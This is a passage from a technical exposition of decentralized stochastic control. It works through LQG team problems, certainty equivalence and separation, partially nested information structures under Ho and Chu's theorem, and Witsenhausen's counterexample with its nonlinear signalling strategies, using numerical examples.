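| Noise variance | Optimal gain on x̂_i | Optimal cost | Certainty-equivalent cost | Pooled-data cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.611 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.444 | 0.778 | 0.792 | 0.733 |
| 9 | 0.476 | 0.905 | 0.913 | 0.879 |

Separation holds in this example because each agent needs only its estimate of x. Certainty equivalence fails because the gain on that estimate is not the full-information gain. Two-way separation also fails because the gain depends on how noisy the sensors are.

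The loss from certainty equivalence is under 2% in every row, but it grows when the effort penalty r is small or the team is large. As r falls towards 0, the optimal actions approach y_i/3, so their sum approaches (y1 + y2)/3, the estimate the agents would form from pooled data. The cost approaches 1/3, and the team loses almost nothing by not pooling its data. Under certainty equivalence, each agent would contribute y_i/4, and the cost would approach 0.375.

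With n agents, r = 1 and noise variance 1, the optimal gain on the estimate is 1/(2 + (n − 1)/2), while the full-information gain is 1/(n + 1).

| Number of agents | Optimal cost | Certainty-equivalent cost | Pooled-data cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.611 | 0.556 |
| 10 | 0.231 | 0.360 | 0.174 |
| 100 | 0.029 | 0.262 | 0.020 |

A least-squares estimate allows for noise by moving the observation towards the prior mean, here by half. Across 100 agents the noise averages out, but this shift does not, because it is in the same direction for every agent. Under certainty equivalence the agents' actions therefore add up to only about half of x. The optimal rule corrects for this with a higher gain for every agent.

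### When certainty equivalence returns

The stationarity condition also gives an exact test for certainty equivalence. Let u_i* be agent i's full-information action, which satisfies

sum over j of m_ij u_j* = z_i

for every agent i. Certainty equivalence would have agent i choose its estimate of that action, û_i = E[u_i* | y_i]. Take the mean of the full-information equation given y_i and subtract the stationarity condition. The certainty-equivalent strategies are optimal exactly when, for every agent i,

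sum over j ≠ i of m_ij E[u_j* − û_j | y_i] = 0.

Each term in the sum is the error agent i expects in agent j's estimate, multiplied by the weight that couples their actions in the quadratic objective. In the two-agent example, y1 has covariance 1/2 with the error in agent 2's estimate of x, so agent 1 can partly predict that error and the condition fails.

The condition holds in several kinds of team:

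- If the cost contains no product of different agents' actions, every m_ij in the sum is zero. With the cost (x − u1)² + u1² + (x − u2)² + u2², for instance, each agent faces a problem of its own and chooses x̂_i/2, whatever the other agent knows.
- If all the agents have the same data, each can compute the others' estimates exactly, and the data cannot predict the errors in those estimates.
- If each agent's data are unrelated to the other agents' errors, the conditional means vanish even when the actions interact. Suppose the cost is (u1 − a)² + (u2 − b)² + (u1 + u2 − a − b)², where a and b are independent with mean zero. Agent 1 has a noisy observation of a only, and agent 2 of b only. Each agent's best action is then its estimate of its own target.

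None of these cases requires Gaussian data. If two agents have interacting actions and both want to act in proportion to the same x, the condition holds only if their estimates are identical. It requires agent 1's estimate of x̂2 to equal x̂1, and agent 2's estimate of x̂1 to equal x̂2. The mean of x̂1x̂2 then equals both the mean of x̂1² and the mean of x̂2², so the mean of (x̂1 − x̂2)² is zero and the estimates agree.

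Certainty equivalence fails gradually as the sensor noises become less correlated. If v1 and v2 in the two-agent example have correlation c, the optimal rule is u_i = y_i/(5 + c). At c = 1 the agents see the same number, and the optimal rule is the certainty-equivalent y_i/6. At c = 0 it is y_i/5, as before. At c = −1 the observations are independent, although together they reveal x exactly. Neither agent can predict the other's action, so each uses y_i/4, as it would alone. The cost is 0.500 at c = −1 and 0.667 at c = 1. The team therefore does worst in the case where certainty equivalence is optimal, because the second observation only duplicates the first.

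Barta and Sandell (1978) treated the subject in *Certainty equivalent solutions of quadratic team problems by a decentralized innovations approach*, a report from MIT's Electronic Systems Laboratory. Innovations are the differences between measurements and their predicted values, which the Kalman filter uses to update its estimates.

### When an estimate of the state is not enough

An agent in a one-shot LQG team uses its data to estimate z_i and the other agents' observations, on which their actions depend. When the agents' noises are independent of each other and of the state, each agent needs only its own estimate of the state to do both, whatever the dimensions of x and the observations. For example, if agent 2 sees y2 = C2x + v2 and agent 1 knows nothing about v2, agent 1's estimate of y2 is C2x̂1. Without the Gaussian assumption, each agent needs its conditional distribution of x instead,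 since the others' strategies may be nonlinear.

Separation can fail when an agent knows something about another agent's noise. In the two-agent example, let agent 1 see v2 as well as y1. Agent 2 still sees only y2 = x + v2. Because v2 is independent of x and v1, it gives agent 1 no information about x, and agent 1's estimate remains y1/2. But v2 does help agent 1 predict y2, since

E[y2 | y1, v2] = y1/2 + v2.

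Try u1 = a y1 + b v2 and u2 = k y2. Matching the coefficients of y1 and v2 in agent 1's stationarity condition, and of y2 in agent 2's, gives

2a + k/2 = 1/2

2b + k = 0

2k + a/2 + b/2 = 1/2.

The solution is a = 5/26, b = −3/26 and k = 3/13. Agent 1 gives v2 a negative weight, although v2 carries no information about x, because agent 2 cannot tell v2 from the state and its action therefore includes the unwanted term (3/13)v2. Agent 1 cancels only half of this term, because the effort needed to cancel more would outweigh the reduction in error. This partial cancellation lets agent 2 respond more strongly to its own observation, with a gain of 0.231 instead of 0.2. The cost falls from 0.600 to 15/26, or about 0.577.

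This is even slightly better than letting agent 1 see agent 2's observation. If agent 1 sees y1 and y2 while agent 2 sees only y2, the optimal cost is 7/12, or about 0.583, although agent 1 then has a better estimate of x.

The example needs an agent with two pieces of data. If an agent observes only one number, such as y1, any rule based on y1 is also a rule based on the estimate y1/2, so separation cannot fail. The example also depends on the choice of state. If the state were the pair (x, v2), agent 1's estimate of it would be (y1/2, v2), and its action would depend on the data only through that estimate. Adding enough of the noise to the state can always restore separation, but the resulting "estimate" may be no simpler than the data.

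A more general approach is to look for a sufficient statistic, a summary of an agent's data that preserves everything relevant to the decision. It lets the designer compress the measurements without losing performance and search a smaller set of strategies. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* discusses Wu and Lall's definition for teams. In the example, agent 1's estimates of x and y2 together form a sufficient statistic.

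### A common part and a private part

Teams often have some data in common. Return to the original two-agent example and let both agents also see y0 = x + v0, where v0 is independent noise with variance 1. From y0 alone, either agent can compute the common estimate x̂0 = y0/2. Agent i's own estimate, from y0 and y_i together, is x̂_i = (y0 + y_i)/3. The optimal rule is

u_i = (1/3) x̂0 + (3/7)(x̂_i − x̂0).

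The gain on the common estimate is the full-information gain, 1/3. The gain on the private correction, the change in the estimate from observing y_i, is higher. Once both agents know y0, the remaining variance of x is 1/2, so the weight on the new information in y_i is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1) = 1/3. Putting ρ = 1/3 and r = 1 into the earlier formula gives a private gain of 1/(2 + 1/3) = 3/7. The cost is 11/21, or about 0.524, compared with 0.531 under certainty equivalence and 0.500 if the agents pooled all three observations.

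Strict separation fails here because one estimate of x does not determine agent 1's action. Agent 1's own estimate is 1 both when y0 = 3 and y1 = 0 and when y0 = 0 and y1 = 3, but its best action is 0.286 in the first case and 0.429 in the second. Agent 1 acts less in the first case because agent 2 has also seen the high observation and will respond to it. A weaker form of separation still holds, in which each agent needs two estimates, its own and the common one.

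The same division exists in every static quadratic team whose members have some data D in common. Average each agent's stationarity condition over its private data, holding D fixed. Since every agent knows D, the average of E[u_j | agent i's data] is just E[u_j | D], and the condition becomes

sum over j of m_ij E[u_j | D] = E[z_i | D].

This is the equation for a team whose members all have the same data D. The average action given D is therefore always the certainty-equivalent action based on D, whatever the sensor noise. Subtracting this equation from the original condition leaves a second team problem for the private corrections, which all average to zero given D. Its gains depend on how well each agent can predict the others' corrections, and therefore on the noise. The cost also splits between the two problems, because the cross terms average to zero given D. In the example, the common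 part contributes 1/6 and the private part 5/14, for a total of 11/21. The derivation does not use the Gaussian assumption, which serves only to make the estimates and the private corrections linear.

The prior mean of the state is also common data. If x in the original example had mean μ instead of 0, the optimal rule would be u_i = μ/3 + 0.2(y_i − μ).

If agent 2 sees y1 and y2 while agent 1 sees only y1, all of agent 1's information is common to both agents. Agent 1 follows the certainty-equivalent rule x̂1/3, even though agent 2 knows more. Agent 2 uses x̂1/3 plus a private correction equal to half the difference between the pooled estimate and x̂1. The gain on this correction is one half because agent 1 has no private data and cannot contribute to it. The cost is 7/12, the same as when agent 1 was better informed.

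In Bagchi and Başar's continuous-time problem, each agent makes one noisy observation of a system's initial state and then acts on the system without observing it again. A Riccati equation gives the gain on the prior mean. A separate pair of equations, the only ones that contain the noise, gives the gain on the difference between the observation and its expected value.

The common part can differ from the full-information rule if the agents have private knowledge about something other than the state. *Optimal Decentralized Control of a Stochastically Switched System with Local Parameter Knowledge*, by Mishra, Langbort and Dullerud, studies a system in which each agent's sensors and actuators switch at random between settings that only that agent knows at the time. For a single time step, the optimal action again has two parts. The first is the action that would be optimal if the agents saw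 the state but not each other's settings, evaluated at the mean of the state. The second corrects for the agent's own measurement.

A small version of their problem shows the effect. Suppose each agent's action works with probability 1/2 and otherwise has no effect on the state. Each agent knows only whether its own action works. The costs and noise are as in the original example. An agent whose action works uses a gain of 0.400 on the prior mean and 0.444 on its private correction, compared with 0.333 and 0.400 if both actions always worked. The gains are larger because the other agent's action may have no effect.

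Mishra and colleagues then apply the one-step solution at every stage of a longer problem in which agents share their data after one step, so every agent knows all past data.

### Relaxing the conditions

If the data are not Gaussian, the optimum is still unique and the stationarity conditions still identify it, but the strategies are generally nonlinear. Suppose again that x is +1 or −1 with equal probability and that the noise is unchanged, so agent i's conditional mean is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(y_i). If agent 2 uses u2 = g tanh(y2), its average action is 0.55g when x = 1 and −0.55g when x = −1, so agent 1's estimate of u2 is 0.55g tanh(y1). The condition 2g + 0.55g = 1 gives

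u_i = 0.392 tanh(y_i).

Here 0.55 replaces ρ, since both are the share of the variance of x that an agent's estimate explains. The optimal cost is 0.568. The best linear rule and its cost are still 0.2 y_i and 0.600, because the cost of a linear rule depends only on variances and covariances, which are the same as in the Gaussian example. Certainty equivalence with the exact conditional mean has cost 0.578, so in this example the right estimate with the wrong gain does better than the best linear rule.

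Linear rules often do better than this in large problems. Kulkarni (2016), in *Near-Optimality of Linear Strategies for Static Teams with 'Big' Non-Gaussian Noise*, studied static teams with linear observations, quadratic costs and noise whose density has a concave logarithm. Uniform, exponential and Gaussian noise meet this condition, but a two-valued unknown does not. As the number of random quantities grows relative to the size of the team and its observations, linear strategies approach the optimum in most such problems. A plausible reason is that each observation then mixes many random quantities, which usually makes it close to Gaussian. Because the result does not cover every problem, it cannot guarantee that a linear rule is good enough for a particular team.

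Gattami (2007) solved the static linear-quadratic team problem both for the average over random noise and for the worst case over all disturbances. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general static team problem is NP-hard without the quadratic and Gaussian structure, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. This is consistent with Radner's theorem because, for a general cost, many sets of strategies may satisfy the stationarity conditions, and finding the best set may require an exhaustive search.

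Part of Radner's theorem can also fail when a team has infinitely many members. Mahajan and colleagues consider such a team, whose cost is the average cost per member. Each agent's strategy has a negligible effect on this average, so strategies that no agent can improve alone may be far from optimal. Mahajan and colleagues instead show that a strategy for the infinite team is optimal if its average cost matches, in the limit, that of the optimal strategies for finite teams of increasing size. They apply this test to a line of agents in which each agent's cost depends on its neighbours' actions.

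Teams with infinitely many members arise from dynamic problems. Ho and Chu showed that certain dynamic LQG teams are equivalent to static ones in which an agent who acts at several times counts as several agents. If the original problem has no final time, the equivalent static team is infinite.

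## Information structures: when acting in sequence keeps linear rules optimal

Radner's theorem covers teams in which no agent's action affects what another agent observes. It does not cover most control problems, because an agent who observes the changing state also observes the effects of other agents' actions.

The two-agent example becomes a dynamic team if the agents act in sequence. Agent 1 sees y1 = x + v1 and chooses u1, which moves the state from x to x + u1. Agent 2 then sees o2 = x + u1 + v2 and chooses u2. The cost is the mean of (x + u1 + u2)² + u1² + u2². This is the earlier cost with the signs of the actions reversed, so the agents now try to bring the state to zero. As before, x, v1 and v2 are independent with variance 1.

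Suppose agent 2 sees only that o2 = 2. Its estimate of x then depends on agent 1's strategy. If agent 1 never acts, the estimate is 1. If agent 1 uses u1 = −y1/2, the estimate is 2/3. If agent 1 uses u1 = −y1, then o2 = v2 − v1, which contains no information about x, and the estimate is 0.

Ho and Chu identify two ways in which this undermines Radner's argument. If agent 1's strategy is nonlinear, o2 is not Gaussian. And u1 now enters the cost twice, directly and through agent 2's response to o2. With agent 2's strategy written as γ2, agent 1 faces the mean of

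(x + u1 + γ2(x + u1 + v2))² + u1² + γ2(x + u1 + v2)².

When agent 2's observation depends on u1, the expected cost under a fixed rule γ2 need not be convex in u1, even though the cost is quadratic in the two actions. Agent 1's stationarity condition also contains the derivative of γ2, a function the team is still trying to find.

### Classical, partially nested and nonclassical information

Whether these difficulties can be removed depends on what the later agent knows about the earlier one's data. The standard classification has three classes:

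- Classical: every agent knows everything that the agents who acted before it knew. For example, agent 1 acts at step 1 on y1, and agent 2 acts at step 2 on y1 and o2.
- Partially nested: if an agent's action affects another agent's data, the affected agent knows what the acting agent knew. For example, agent 1 acts at step 1 on y1, then both agents act at step 2. Agent 2 knows y1 and o2, while agent 1 knows y1 and its own new observation, o3 = x + u1 + v3. The first action affects both new observations, and both agents know y1. The information is not classical, because neither agent knows the other's new observation.
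- Nonclassical: anything that is not partially nested. For example, agent 1 acts at step 1 on y1, and agent 2 acts at step 2 on o2 alone.

Classical information and the information in any static team are both special cases of partially nested information. Static teams satisfy the condition trivially because no member's action affects what another member observes.

Influence can be indirect. If agent 1's action affects agent 2's data, and agent 2's action affects agent 3's, then agent 3 must know what both of the others knew. Ho and Chu draw a diagram with solid lines for influence and dotted lines for memory or communication, so a designer can check the condition from the diagram. In a chain of command, subordinates at the same level do not need to talk to each other if their actions do not affect each other's data.

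The classification counts each action separately, so a team with one member can have nonclassical information. This happens when the member acts, forgets the data used to choose the action, and later observes the result.

### Ho and Chu's theorem

Ho and Chu proved that an LQG team with partially nested information has a unique optimal set of strategies, and that each strategy is linear in the agent's data. The cost must be strictly convex in the actions, as in Radner's theorem. The proof converts the dynamic team into a static one:

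1. Arrange the actions in order, and write each agent's data as a linear function of the initial state and the noise, plus fixed multiples of earlier actions.
2. The agents whom no earlier action affects already have static data.
3. Take the next agent in the order. For every earlier action that appears in its data, it knows what the acting agent knew. It also knows that agent's strategy, because the team chose all the strategies together. It can therefore compute the action and subtract its effect.
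4. The agent can also reverse the subtraction, so the original and the cleaned data contain the same information. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each later agent.
5. Every set of strategies for the original team now has a counterpart that uses the cleaned data and produces the same actions, whatever the noise. The cost is therefore the same, and the correspondence also works in reverse.
6. The cleaned data are Gaussian and no action affects them, so Radner's theorem gives a unique linear optimum.
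7. The cleaned data are the original data minus linear functions of earlier data, so the optimal strategies are also linear in the original data.

Steps 1 to 5 do not use the quadratic cost or the Gaussian assumption. The observations need not be linear, provided that an agent who knows the earlier actions can solve for the part of an observation that does not depend on them. The argument does require deterministic strategies, because if agent 1 randomised, agent 2 could know y1 and still not know u1. This restriction does not worsen the team's best performance, because some optimal set of strategies is always deterministic.

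The noises can also be correlated with each other and over time, as long as they are jointly Gaussian, whereas the single-agent rule −K(t)x̂(t) relied on independent disturbances. Without Gaussian noise, a designer can still look for the best linear strategies. *Best Linear Controllers for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Afshari and Mahajan, 2025) shows for several models that the best linear strategies have the same form as the optimal strategies under Gaussian noise.

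### The proof in numbers

Let agent 2 know y1 as well as o2. Whatever strategy γ1 the team has chosen for agent 1, agent 2 can compute u1 = γ1(y1) and subtract it:

o2 − γ1(y1) = x + v2 = y2.

Agent 2 now has y1 and y2, and agent 1 has y1. This is a static team from the previous section, apart from the signs of the actions, and its optimal strategies are

u1 = −y1/6

u2 = −y1/12 − y2/6.

Agent 2 sees o2 rather than y2. Since u1 = −y1/6, it can substitute y2 = o2 + y1/6, which gives

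u2 = −y1/9 − o2/6.

The cost is 7/12, or about 0.583, the same as in the static team. If y1 = 2 and o2 = 1, agent 1 chooses −0.33 and agent 2 chooses −0.39.

If agent 2 no longer has y1, it still knows the function γ1 but not its input, so it cannot compute u1 and step 3 fails. The later steps fail too, because no static team with the same cost function replaces the original one.

It is still possible to find the best linear strategies. With u1 = −a y1 and u2 = −b o2, the cost is

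(1 − 2a + 2a²)(1 − 2b + 2b²) + 2a² + 2b².

The minimum is at a = b ≈ 0.202, where the cost is about 0.622. Neither agent can improve on this pair alone, even with a nonlinear strategy, because the best response to a linear strategy is linear here. In a static team, Radner's theorem would then imply that the pair is optimal. Here, the agents might still do better by switching to nonlinear strategies together, as they can in Witsenhausen's 1968 problem, where agent 2 also lacks agent 1's data.

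Linear strategies can be optimal even when the information is nonclassical. Suppose agent 2 sees u1 exactly, along with o2, but not y1, which makes the information nonclassical by definition. If agent 1 uses u1 = −y1/6, agent 2 can recover y1 by multiplying u1 by −6, and the team reaches the cost of 7/12 with linear strategies. The team cannot do better, because u1 gives agent 2 no information beyond what y1 would.

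Yüksel and Saldi (2017), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures, and Optimal Solutions*, give a different kind of example. Two agents each steer their own state, and both actions also move a third state that both agents see through noise. The information is nonclassical because each agent could use the third state to send messages and neither knows the other's data. But the cost does not depend on the third state, and each agent already sees its own state more clearly than the other agent does. Neither would learn anything useful from a message, so the optimal strategies are linear. The three-way classification depends only on who can affect whose data, not on whether anyone would gain by doing so.

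### Where the convexity lies

Radner's theorem depends on convexity: averaging two sets of strategies must not cost more than the average of their costs. The sequential example fails this test. Consider two poor pairs of strategies and their average:

| Strategies | Cost |
|---|---|
| u1 = 2y1, u2 = 0 | 21 |
| u1 = 0, u2 = 2o2 | 21 |
| The average: u1 = y1, u2 = o2 | 29 |

The average costs more because agent 2 responds to o2, which now includes agent 1's action. The two agents' mistakes therefore compound.

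Agent 2's strategy does not use y1 in these pairs, so they are available whether or not agent 2 knows y1. The team with classical information is therefore not convex either, if one averages strategies as functions of what agent 2 actually sees. It becomes convex when one writes them as functions of the cleaned observation y2. In that form, the second pair is u1 = 0, u2 = 2y2, and its average with the first is u1 = y1, u2 = y2, which has a cost of only 15. If agent 2 does not know y1, it cannot compute y2, so its strategies cannot be rewritten this way.

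Yüksel and Saldi state that a partially nested team is convex if it has a static form and its cost is convex in the actions. As the numerical example illustrates, this holds for strategies that use the cleaned data but can fail for strategies that use the original data. Sanjari, Başar and Yüksel (2021) found in *Isomorphism Properties of Optimality and Equilibrium Solutions under Equivalent Information Structure Transformations* that optimal strategies correspond between a partially nested team and its static form, but person-by-person optimal strategies need not. This is because changing one agent's strategy while holding the other's fixed has different effects in the two forms. When only agent 1 changes its strategy, agent 2's action changes if its strategy uses o2, because o2 changes, but stays the same if its strategy uses y2.

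In the sequential example with y1 shared, the optimum is the only pair of strategies that neither agent can improve alone, in both the original team and its static form. With other cost functions there may be other such pairs, and a designer who looks for person-by-person optimal strategies in the original team may stop at one that is not person-by-person optimal in the static form.

### Changing the probabilities instead of the data

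Witsenhausen found another way to turn a dynamic team into a static one, and it does not require partially nested information. According to his *Equivalent stochastic control problems* (1988), the method covers all problems with discrete variables whose agents act in a fixed order, and some of the most studied problems with continuous variables.

The method leaves the strategies alone and changes the probabilities. Let agent 2 see only o2. Given x and u1, o2 is normal with mean x + u1 and variance 1. Now pretend that o2 is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of everything else. This assigns the wrong probability to each outcome. To correct for it, multiply the cost of each outcome by the ratio of the true density to the pretended one, which is

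exp(o2(x + u1) − (x + u1)²/2).

The expected cost of every pair of strategies is then unchanged, but agent 1's action no longer affects agent 2's data, so the team is static. In the general method, the designer does the same for every observation, which makes all the data independent.

The method moves the effect of u1 on the data into the cost, which is no longer quadratic. For the outcome x = 0, o2 = 0 with u2 = 0, the cost changes from 2u1² to 2u1² exp(−u1²/2). The new cost rises to about 1.47 at u1 = 1.41 and then falls to about 0.01 at u1 = 4, so it is not convex. Radner's theorem therefore does not apply, and the method gives no reason to expect linear strategies to be optimal. The three pairs in the table above still have expected costs of 21, 21 and 29, because the method changes neither the strategies nor their expected costs.

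| | Ho and Chu | Witsenhausen |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Subtract the effect of earlier actions | Reweight the outcomes |
| Main requirement | Partially nested information | One reference distribution for each observation |
| Strategies | Rewritten, in a way that depends on earlier agents' strategies | Unchanged |
| Cost function | Unchanged | Multiplied by a ratio of densities |
| Person-by-person optima carry over | Not in general | Yes |

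The same reference distribution must work for all earlier actions and all values of the noise. If an observation includes independent Gaussian noise, a normal distribution works. If agent 2 sees u1 exactly and u1 can be any real number, no reference distribution works, because the true distribution puts all its weight on the single point u1 and no distribution can give positive weight to every real number.

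Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, say the method was slow to catch on because Witsenhausen did not show how to construct the reference distribution. Later work identified the construction with a discrete-time version of Girsanov's theorem, a standard tool for changing probabilities in continuous-time problems. Telsang and colleagues use it to derive a pair of nonlinear integral equations for person-by-person optimal strategies in Witsenhausen's 1968 problem, and they solve these equations numerically. Ho and Chu's method, in contrast, leads to linear equations for a few gains.

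Mahajan and colleagues thought the method had little practical use, since little is known about solving static teams that are not LQG. It has been more useful for proving that optimal strategies exist. Gupta and colleagues used it to prove this for most LQG teams whose members share no observations, including a vector version of the 1968 problem, but their proof does not provide the strategies.

### What a linear optimum leaves open

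Partially nested information guarantees that the optimal strategies are linear and that they can be found by solving a convex static problem. It does not guarantee certainty equivalence or separation, but with classical information both follow from the single-agent theory. In the worked example, agent 1 chooses −1/3 times its estimate of x, and agent 2 chooses −1/2 times its estimate of x + u1. These are the same gains as with full information.

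The partially nested example, where both agents act at step 2, is different. Let the cost be the mean of the squared final state plus the three squared actions, with all noise variances equal to 1. At the first step, agent 1 chooses −1/4 of its estimate of x, the full-information gain. At the second step, let ŝ0 be the estimate of x + u1 from y1, which both agents can compute, and let ŝi be agent i's own estimate, which also uses its new observation. The optimal action is

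−(1/3)ŝ0 − (3/7)(ŝi − ŝ0).

Certainty equivalence and strict separation both fail here for the same reasons as in the static team with a common observation. The cost is 0.482, compared with 0.489 under certainty equivalence.

Even without common data, an agent's own estimate of the state may not be enough to determine its optimal action. Suppose the state moves from x(1), with variance 1, to x(2) = x(1) + w, where w has variance 1, regardless of the agents' actions. Each of two agents observes the state at both times through private noise of variance 1 and remembers both observations. At time 2 they choose u1 and u2 to minimize the mean of (x(2) − u1 − u2)² + u1² + u2². Agent i's estimate of x(2) is 1/5 of its first observation plus 3/5 of its second. Its optimal action is 2/31 of the first plus 7/31 of the second, which is not a multiple of the estimate. For example, observations of 3 and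 0 and observations of 0 and 1 both give an estimate of 0.6, but the optimal actions are 0.194 and 0.226 respectively. The loss from using the best multiple of the estimate is small, with a cost of 0.9684 instead of 0.9677.

In this problem a single number still suffices. The optimal action is one third of the estimate that a Kalman filter would produce if the noise variance were 2/3 instead of 1. To see why, let X be the covariance matrix of the state's history and c its covariance with the current state. Each agent's observations have covariance X + I, where I is the identity matrix, and the covariance between the two agents' observations is X. The stationarity condition for the vector of weights k is therefore

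2(X + I)k + Xk = c, or 3(X + (2/3)I)k = c.

This also holds at every later time, so each agent can run the modified filter and discard its old data. The number each agent stores is not its conditional mean of the state, and the calculation used to find it relied on the symmetry between the agents.

Under Ho and Chu's theorem, the action at step 100 is linear in the data, but it may depend on a hundred or more separate weights, all of them different at step 101. Afshari and Mahajan point out that the theorem gives no general way to find a fixed-size summary of the data like the one the Kalman filter provides. Such a summary may not exist even when strategies are linear. They cite an example by Whittle and Rudge in which agents share no data and the best linear strategies have no finite-dimensional form. Researchers have found fixed-size summaries and Riccati equations for the gains in particular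 partially nested patterns, such as chains of agents, but they had to work them out separately for each pattern.

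## Witsenhausen's counterexample: actions that also send signals

Without partially nested information, linear strategies may still be optimal, or their cost may be many times that of the best nonlinear strategies. Witsenhausen's *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (1968) gives the simplest problem in which linear strategies are not optimal, with two agents who each act once.

### The problem

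- The initial state x0 is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
- Agent 1 sees x0 exactly and chooses u1, which moves the state to x1 = x0 + u1. This costs k²u1².
- Agent 2 sees y = x1 + v, where v is independent normal noise with variance 1, and chooses u2. The team pays (x1 − u2)², the square of what is left of the state.

Agent 1 observes x0 exactly, and the cost penalizes its action u1. Agent 2 observes only y, a noisy measurement of x1, and its action is not penalized. The information is nonclassical because u1 affects y and agent 2 does not know x0. If agent 2 knew x0, it could compute x1 and cancel it exactly, so agent 1 would never need to act and the cost would be 0.

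For any strategy of agent 1, agent 2's best action is the conditional mean of x1 given y, so the designer only has to choose the function that maps x0 to x1. If agent 1 does nothing, the cost is σ²/(1 + σ²), which is always below 1. If agent 1 cancels the state completely, the cost is k²σ², so the optimal cost is at most the smaller of these two values.

Most numerical work uses k = 0.2 and σ = 5. Then k²σ² = 1, so the two simple strategies have almost the same cost, 0.9615 and 1.

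### The best linear strategies

Suppose agent 1 sets x1 = a x0. In the standard case the cost is

(1 − a)² + 25a²/(1 + 25a²),

where agent 1's effort gives the first term and agent 2's estimation error gives the second. Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, give an exact solution for the case kσ = 1. If k is below 1/2, the lowest linear cost is 1 − k², and two different values of a attain it.

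| Agent 1's strategy | Effort | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = x0 (do nothing) | 0 | 0.9615 | 0.9615 |
| x1 = 0.958 x0 | 0.0017 | 0.9583 | 0.9600 |
| x1 = 0.303 x0 | 0.4855 | 0.6968 | 1.1823 |
| x1 = 0.042 x0 | 0.9183 | 0.0417 | 0.9600 |
| x1 = 0 (cancel) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best linear strategies save only 0.16% compared with doing nothing.

The three strategies in the middle rows are all person-by-person optimal when agent 2 responds with its conditional mean. As in the earlier sequential example, the best response to a linear strategy is linear, so neither agent can lower the cost by changing only its own strategy. One of these pairs has a cost of 1.18, which is worse than doing nothing.

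### Moving the state to one of two points

Now let agent 1 move the state to +5 if x0 is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The mean squared distance it moves the state is 50 − 50√(2/π), or about 10.1, so its control cost is 0.4042. Agent 2 only has to work out which of the two points the state is at. They are ten noise standard deviations apart, so it is almost never wrong, and its error adds about 0.00002 to the cost. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, compute the total as 0.40425, less than half the best linear cost.

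Moving the points closer together saves effort, which is lowest at ±3.99, the average distance of x0 from zero. Zhu and Başar find that the best two-point strategy costs about 0.3648. They also show, without numerical integration, that the cost is below 0.3742 if the points are ±4 and agent 2 subtracts 4 or −4 according to the sign of y.

Agent 1 chooses its action partly to inform agent 2, who will observe the effect. This is called signalling. Ho recalls in *Review of The Witsenhausen problem* that the result was a complete surprise at the time, because the problem seemed to have all the mathematical properties that make a problem easy to solve.

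A linear strategy cannot make x1 easy to estimate with only a small control action, because it leaves x1 normally distributed. For a normal x1 with variance P, agent 2's mean squared error is P/(1 + P), so agent 1 has to cancel nearly all of the state to make the error small. With the two-point strategy, x1 has a variance of 25 and agent 2's error is 0.00002, whereas a normal x1 with the same variance would give an error of 0.96. Among all distributions with a given variance, the normal is the hardest to estimate through Gaussian noise, and agent 1 needs a nonlinear strategy to give x1 any other distribution.

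### More levels and sloping steps

With more points, agent 1 moves the state a shorter distance, but agent 2 confuses neighbouring points more often. Lee, Lau and Ho (2001) searched over staircase strategies, in which x1 takes a finite number of levels, and found that seven levels work best in the standard case: 0, ±6.5, ±13.2 and ±19.9. A rough calculation shows why this spacing is reasonable. If x0 is spread evenly between levels 6.5 apart, its mean square distance from the nearest one is 6.5²/12, or about 3.5, which adds 0.14 to the objective through agent 1's effort. Agent 2 mistakes one level for the next only when the noise exceeds about 3.25 in magnitude, which happens roughly 0.1% of the time.

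Lee, Lau and Ho also found that the cost falls further if each step slopes slightly upwards. Their best strategy has a cost of 0.1673, of which 0.1319 is effort and 0.0354 is estimation error. *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012) reached 0.16692462 by treating agent 1 as an encoder and agent 2 as a decoder and improving the two together. Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose (2014) lowered the cost to about 0.16692291 with deterministic annealing, a search method that starts with randomised strategies and gradually removes the randomness.

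Zhao, Le Treust and Oechtering (2025), in *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample*, explain the slope as a compromise between two extremes. Agent 1 can move every state in an interval to the same point, which produces a flat step and makes estimation easy but takes effort. Or it can shift every state in the interval by the same amount, so that x1 still rises one for one with x0. This takes less effort but leaves agent 2 more to estimate. Numerical solutions have nearly flat steps when the penalty on effort is small and slopes close to one when it is large.

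Mitter and Sahai (1999) proved that the ratio of the best linear cost to the cost of a nonlinear strategy can be arbitrarily large. For example, with k = 0.01 and σ = 100, the best linear cost is 0.9999. If agent 1 instead moves the state to the nearest multiple of 10, and agent 2 rounds y to the nearest multiple of 10, agent 1's effort adds about 0.0008 to the cost and agent 2's error adds about 0.00006. The linear cost is more than a thousand times this total.

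No one has found an exact optimal strategy for the standard case. Ho notes that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved a discrete version of the problem NP-complete in 1986, so, like the general static team problem, it probably can't be solved efficiently.

### Which property fails

Agent 2 still acts on its conditional mean, and with the same gain of 1 that it would use if it saw x1. In that narrow sense, both separation and certainty equivalence hold for agent 2. But, as in the sequential example, the estimate depends on agent 1's strategy. Suppose agent 2 observes y = 1:

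| Agent 1's strategy | Agent 2's estimate of x1 |
|---|---|
| x1 = 0.958 x0 | 0.96 |
| x1 = 0.042 x0 | 0.04 |
| x1 = ±5, with the sign of x0 | 5.00 |

Agent 2 cannot interpret its observation without knowing which strategy agent 1 uses, so two-way separation fails. A designer cannot build the estimator and the decision rule one at a time, because each is right only in combination with the other. Starting from the best linear pair with a = 0.958, here is what happens if the agents change to the two-point strategies separately or together:

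| Who changes to the two-point strategy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Neither agent | 0.96 |
| Agent 1 only | 1.37 |
| Agent 2 only | about 9.7 |
| Both agents | 0.40 |

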